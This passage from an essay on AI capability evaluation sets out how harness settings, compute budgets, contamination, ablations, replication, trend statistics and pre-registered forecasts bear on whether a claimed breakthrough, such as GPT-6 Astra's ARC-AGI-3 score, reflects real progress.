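| Replication by another group | Months | Trusting a result that nobody else can produce |
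| Trend statistics | About a year | Mistaking one lucky score for a break in the trend |
| Forecasts recorded in advance | Up to a year | Choosing the trend line after seeing the data |

### The same software

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, at a cost of $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with those features when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

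But many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was obtained with the standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake in its launch coverage.

Testing every model in the same harness prevents such comparisons, but it can understate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. With these two settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

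If the tripling applies to Sol's 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% with OpenAI's settings. That is the fairer figure to compare with Astra's 99.9%, although OpenAI's settings may differ slightly from the harness ARC Prize used. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, so the model itself must have improved a lot at these games. Evaluators can check this within days by testing the old and new models in both harnesses.

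### The same budget

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed evaluating models with curves that plot performance against compute. In *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, he said that one score per benchmark made sense for GPT-2 but stopped making sense when reasoning models arrived. He praised ARC Prize for moving away from single scores early. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the results of the same model at different reasoning levels and labels the harness.

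Suppose an old model scores 40% at a cost of $1 per problem, 50% at $10 and 60% at $100, and a company then announces a new model that scores 70%. If the new model cost $10 per problem, its score is evidence of a better method, because the old model would probably have needed about 100 times as much money to match it. The same score at $1,000 per problem is not, because the old model might have done just as well with that budget.

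Changing the token limit partway through a trend can create a false jump in measured capability. With a higher token limit in AISI's hacking tests, leading models could complete tasks about seven times as long. At the lower limit, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months. An evaluator who tested one model at the lower limit and the next at the higher one would therefore see about 13 months of apparent progress, even if the models were equally good.

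The token budget also affects the measured speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Some models announced as the first to complete a task may only be the first that were given enough tokens. On one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Before crediting a new model with a first, evaluators should give older models the same budget, as Brundage wanted to do with AlphaGo's rivals.

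METR (2026) explains when a single number can summarise a whole curve. The score at a fixed budget works if extra spending hardly changes it. The cost of reaching a fixed score shows how much cheaper a capability has become, but it is undefined for an old model that can't reach that score at any budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), quoted by METR, finds that new models seem to improve mainly by completing harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, so a comparison restricted to scores that both models can reach could miss most of a jump.

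*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* points out that a flat curve may mean that extra compute doesn't help, or only that the test gave the model no way to use it. The unit also matters, because prices fall over time, a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and hours don't show how many copies were running. METR would also count the cost of any experiments an agent runs. It would tell the agent its budget at the start, since an agent with a week to work may begin differently from one with a day.

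### Problems the model can't have seen

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. Evaluators can test for this with problems written after training ended or kept secret.

Testers should also run the old model on the fresh problems, because these may be harder than the public ones. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the old model falls from 50% on the public problems to 45% on the fresh ones, while the new model falls from 80% to 50%. The new model's lead has shrunk from 30 points to 5, so most of its apparent gain probably came from familiarity with the public problems.

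Fresh problems take a lot of work to write, so these tests tend to be small. A model that gets half of 50 problems right has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 7 percentage points, so a five-point lead on such a test is very little evidence that one model is better. The problems also become less secret with use, because anyone testing a closed model has to send them to the company's servers.

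With either kind of problem, a good result could still come from heavy spending or a favourable harness. Fresh problems can show that a result is real, but not whether a new method produced it.

### Removing the new part

An ablation can show which part of a system caused an improvement, as it did for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Outsiders can run one within weeks if they have the code. With a closed model, they can usually change only the settings, such as turning reasoning off.

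Such a test removes reasoning only when the model is run, not during training. Astra's 96.7% without reasoning therefore doesn't mean that reasoning contributed little to its success, because training may already have built the benefits into the network. Search during training likewise made AlphaGo Zero's network strong even when it played without searching.

It can also be hard to find a baseline model that hasn't already benefited from the new method. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained its ordinary model, V3, partly on the output of an early version of R1. V3 had therefore already gained something from reasoning, so comparing it with the final R1 would understate the effect of reasoning.

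Small-scale ablations can also understate the importance of inventions whose advantage grows with scale. Epoch AI tested several past inventions on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's 1.5 billion. A test at that size can confirm the value of layer normalization, which speeds up training in small and large networks alike, but it can make an invention like the Transformer look much less important than it is.

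### Work that is hard to mark

A new general ability should help with many kinds of work, so evaluators need to test more than mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that long reasoning gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a compute-equivalent gain four times as large on competition mathematics as on science questions, even though both have definite answers. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that difference equals about six months of progress. OpenAI reportedly found o1-preview hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

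Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a test broader. Epoch AI warns that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, where reasoning models do best. A model could improve on thirty such benchmarks without getting better at running a project.

For work without an answer key, evaluators can ask people to choose between two models' results without knowing which is which. If people prefer the new model 55% of the time, evaluators need about 400 comparisons to be fairly confident that the preference isn't due to chance. A small panel of experts could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

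Evaluators should also choose the tasks before they see any results. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test. Picking examples afterwards can therefore make a good model look like a step backwards or an ordinary one look like a breakthrough.

A jump can be real even if it doesn't spread to other kinds of work, as AlphaGo's advance was, though it helped only with Go. But the claim should then cover only the kind of work in which people have seen the gain.

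### Getting the result again

Fraud, a scoring error and a lucky run all become much less likely when a second group gets the same result. o1 passed this test quickly. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about four points above o1-preview and three below the full o1.

R1 was especially useful evidence because DeepSeek described its training in detail, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the method worked.

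A second group can also appear to replicate a method by training on the first model's answers, which copies the ability without showing how to create it. Failed replications are ambiguous too, because a university with a hundred chips may be unable to reproduce a method that works only in very large training runs. If several groups succeed almost at once, the advance may be real but was probably close to what the field could already do.

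### What a trend line can detect

A real improvement can be hard to distinguish from noise in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a recent model's ECI score is typically about five points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. A model that scores 3 points above the trend is therefore two standard errors above it. Noise alone would produce a score at least that high about 2% of the time if we knew the trend exactly and every model's true score lay on it.

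A 3-point jump is barely detectable in one release, because we don't know the trend exactly and models differ for ordinary reasons. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points. If the models were equally good, an apparent gain of 3 points or more would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

A change in the rate of progress takes longer to notice than a one-off jump. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress sped up in 2024 by about 7 ECI points a year. After about five months, that would add 3 points, which looks exactly like a one-off step of 3 points. After ten months, the faster rate would have added 6 points and the step still only 3, but a 3-point difference is again barely visible in one model.

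Using several releases makes the estimate more precise. Four models would halve the standard error if their errors were independent, but the gain is smaller because the models are scored on many of the same benchmarks, and a flawed benchmark can raise all their scores together.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how well statistics can detect an acceleration, using artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. A program fitted a line with one bend and flagged an acceleration if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. With moderate noise, it usually detected the change within two or three months. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the usual level to four times the usual level, while a bigger acceleration was hardly any easier to detect.

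The program was quick partly because it raised alarms so easily. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. On the real data, it estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024. The threshold was 2, so it raised no alarm and missed the best-documented acceleration in recent AI. The gap between the estimate and the threshold was far smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

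### How long confirmation took

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI published its estimate of the size of the gain nearly eleven months later, on 2 August 2025, according to the dates in its *AI software progress*. It published its test of the break in the trend on 16 April 2026, 19 months after the release. By then the ECI record had risen further, from 136.6 to 158.6.

Some of this delay was avoidable. On Epoch AI's current scale, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, about 11 points above the line for non-reasoning models and well outside its 90% range. Someone with these figures could have been fairly sure of a break seven months after o1-preview, but Epoch AI calculated them later, using some data that weren't yet available. Researchers also had to build a measure that covered enough models and try fitting different curves to it.

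The one-off step equalled eight or nine months of progress, and confirming it took more than twice that long. Anyone who has to act sooner will need to rely on the quicker tests.

### Forecasts written down beforehand

A forecast made in advance prevents people from choosing a convenient trend line after they know the result. Epoch AI's published forecast for the ECI reaches 170.0 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.4 for a new record on that date. A record above 176.4 would suggest that the trend had broken, but a jump the size of o1's would probably stay within the range.

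Even if nothing has changed, about one record in twenty should land above the range by chance. The line covers 13 records over 21 months, or about seven a year, so there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one record in a year will land above the range. Two in a row would be much better evidence of a real jump than one.

A forecast can be only slightly wrong even when the trend really does break. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, by extending the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

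Forecasts also need clear conditions. In 2017 Brown said he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. In 2026 he said the forecast wasn't looking good. He thought existing models could probably write such a novel with enough software around them, but he wanted to see it done with very little. He hadn't specified in 2017 how much software was allowed or who would decide whether the novel was thought-provoking, so people could still disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

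### How much one pass is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 in 20 claimed breakthroughs is real, and a test passes 80% of the real claims and 20% of the false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are real and 950 are false. The test passes 40 real claims and 190 false ones, so a claim that passes has only a 17% chance of being real.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule for odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.20)

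The odds start at 1 to 19, or a 5% chance, and each pass multiplies them by four. If the tests are independent, two passes raise the chance to 46% and three to 77%. A failure divides the odds by four, so two passes and one failure leave the chance at 17%.

Requiring a claim to pass all three tests would also reject 49% of real breakthroughs, because each test wrongly rejects one in five.

In practice the tests are rarely independent. Suppose 95 of the 950 false claims come from models that saw the answers during training, and that these models pass every test based on the same problems. The other 855 false claims pass each test one time in nine. The first test still passes 190 false claims, but the later tests remove far fewer than they would if the tests were independent.

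| Tests passed | Real claims left | False claims left if tests are independent | Chance the claim is real | False claims left if some answers leaked | Chance the claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% | 950 | 5% |
| One | 40 | 190 | 17% | 190 | 17% |
| Two | 32 | 38 | 46% | 106 | 23% |
| Three | 26 | 8 | 77% | 96 | 21% |

If some false claims come from models with leaked answers, the third pass on the same test makes the claim slightly less likely to be real, because those models always pass and real breakthroughs sometimes fail. A second test with fresh problems would help much more. If models with leaked answers did no better on it than the models behind other false claims, passing both tests would raise the chance that the claim is real to about 60%.

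Other flaws can also affect several tests at once. A generous harness raises scores on every benchmark that uses it, and a huge budget helps wherever a program can check the answers. Five mathematics benchmarks run by the same company with the same software are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent tests. A comparison on private problems, a blind test of writing and a replication elsewhere share fewer flaws.

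Companies also choose which results to publish. If a company runs ten independent tests of this kind on a false breakthrough, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. Knowing only that it passed at least one test should raise our estimate that the breakthrough is real from 5% to about 6%. Readers need to know how many tests the company ran, just as they need to know how many mathematics problems it tried.

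The starting share of real claims matters too. If it were 1 in 5, passing one test would raise the chance that a claim is real to 50%. Nobody knows the true share, partly because people soon forget failed claims.

### Why surprise is a poor guide

How surprising a result is depends on what people expected, and many expect too little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

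Suppose an expert expects the ECI record to rise by 7 points a year when it has been rising by 14. After a year of ordinary progress, the record is 7 points higher than the expert predicted. This looks like a sudden gain, equal to six months of progress at the actual rate, and the expert will be surprised again the next year. Someone who always expects a breakthrough within months might instead miss a real one.

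Launch-day praise has the same weakness, and companies choose what to print. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called it "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". His organisation's scores show a very large gain on ARC-AGI-3, but a claim about frontier models in general needs evidence from other kinds of work.

A forecaster's surprise is useful evidence of a real jump when the result falls far outside a range they recorded beforehand and their past forecasts have been accurate. For example, their 90% ranges should have contained the result nine times out of ten. People who didn't write down a forecast can't tell afterwards how wrong they were.

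### Jumps inside a laboratory

Most public trend lines date a model by its release, but the method behind it may have worked much earlier. If Q* did lead to o1, OpenAI knew about an important advance months before it appeared in any public score. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were reading hundreds of manuscripts written by a model they couldn't test.

Delayed releases can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a company's internal models improve steadily by 14 ECI points a year and it releases nothing for ten months, its next public model will score about 12 points higher than its last. Conversely, a company that gains 12 points overnight could release several weakened versions over the following year, making its progress look gradual in the public record.

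Companies could prevent both mistakes by disclosing when each major internal model finished training, how it scored at several budgets, and which harness was used. Researchers could then plot models by the date they first existed. Companies would need to report every major model, since reporting only the best or worst would distort the trend again.

Outside evaluators could check these figures if they had regular access to unreleased models, whether or not a release was planned. They would test the older and new models on their own private problems. METR's investigation of Anthropic came close to this, but readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence that Anthropic removed.

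Access alone wouldn't be enough if evaluators couldn't afford long runs. According to Brown's lecture slides, safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, whereas a government could easily spend $10 million on running a model, at least 100,000 times as much. A model that has been public for months could therefore still have undiscovered abilities that appear only in more expensive runs. Evaluators who spend heavily on today's models can also see early what will be cheap later.

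AISI is trying to reduce the cost by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It also checks whether raising the budget lets a model complete harder tasks, which would show that the original budget was too small. But no one yet knows how reliable such predictions are for very long tasks, and an evaluator who gets access a week before release can't check them with a month-long run.
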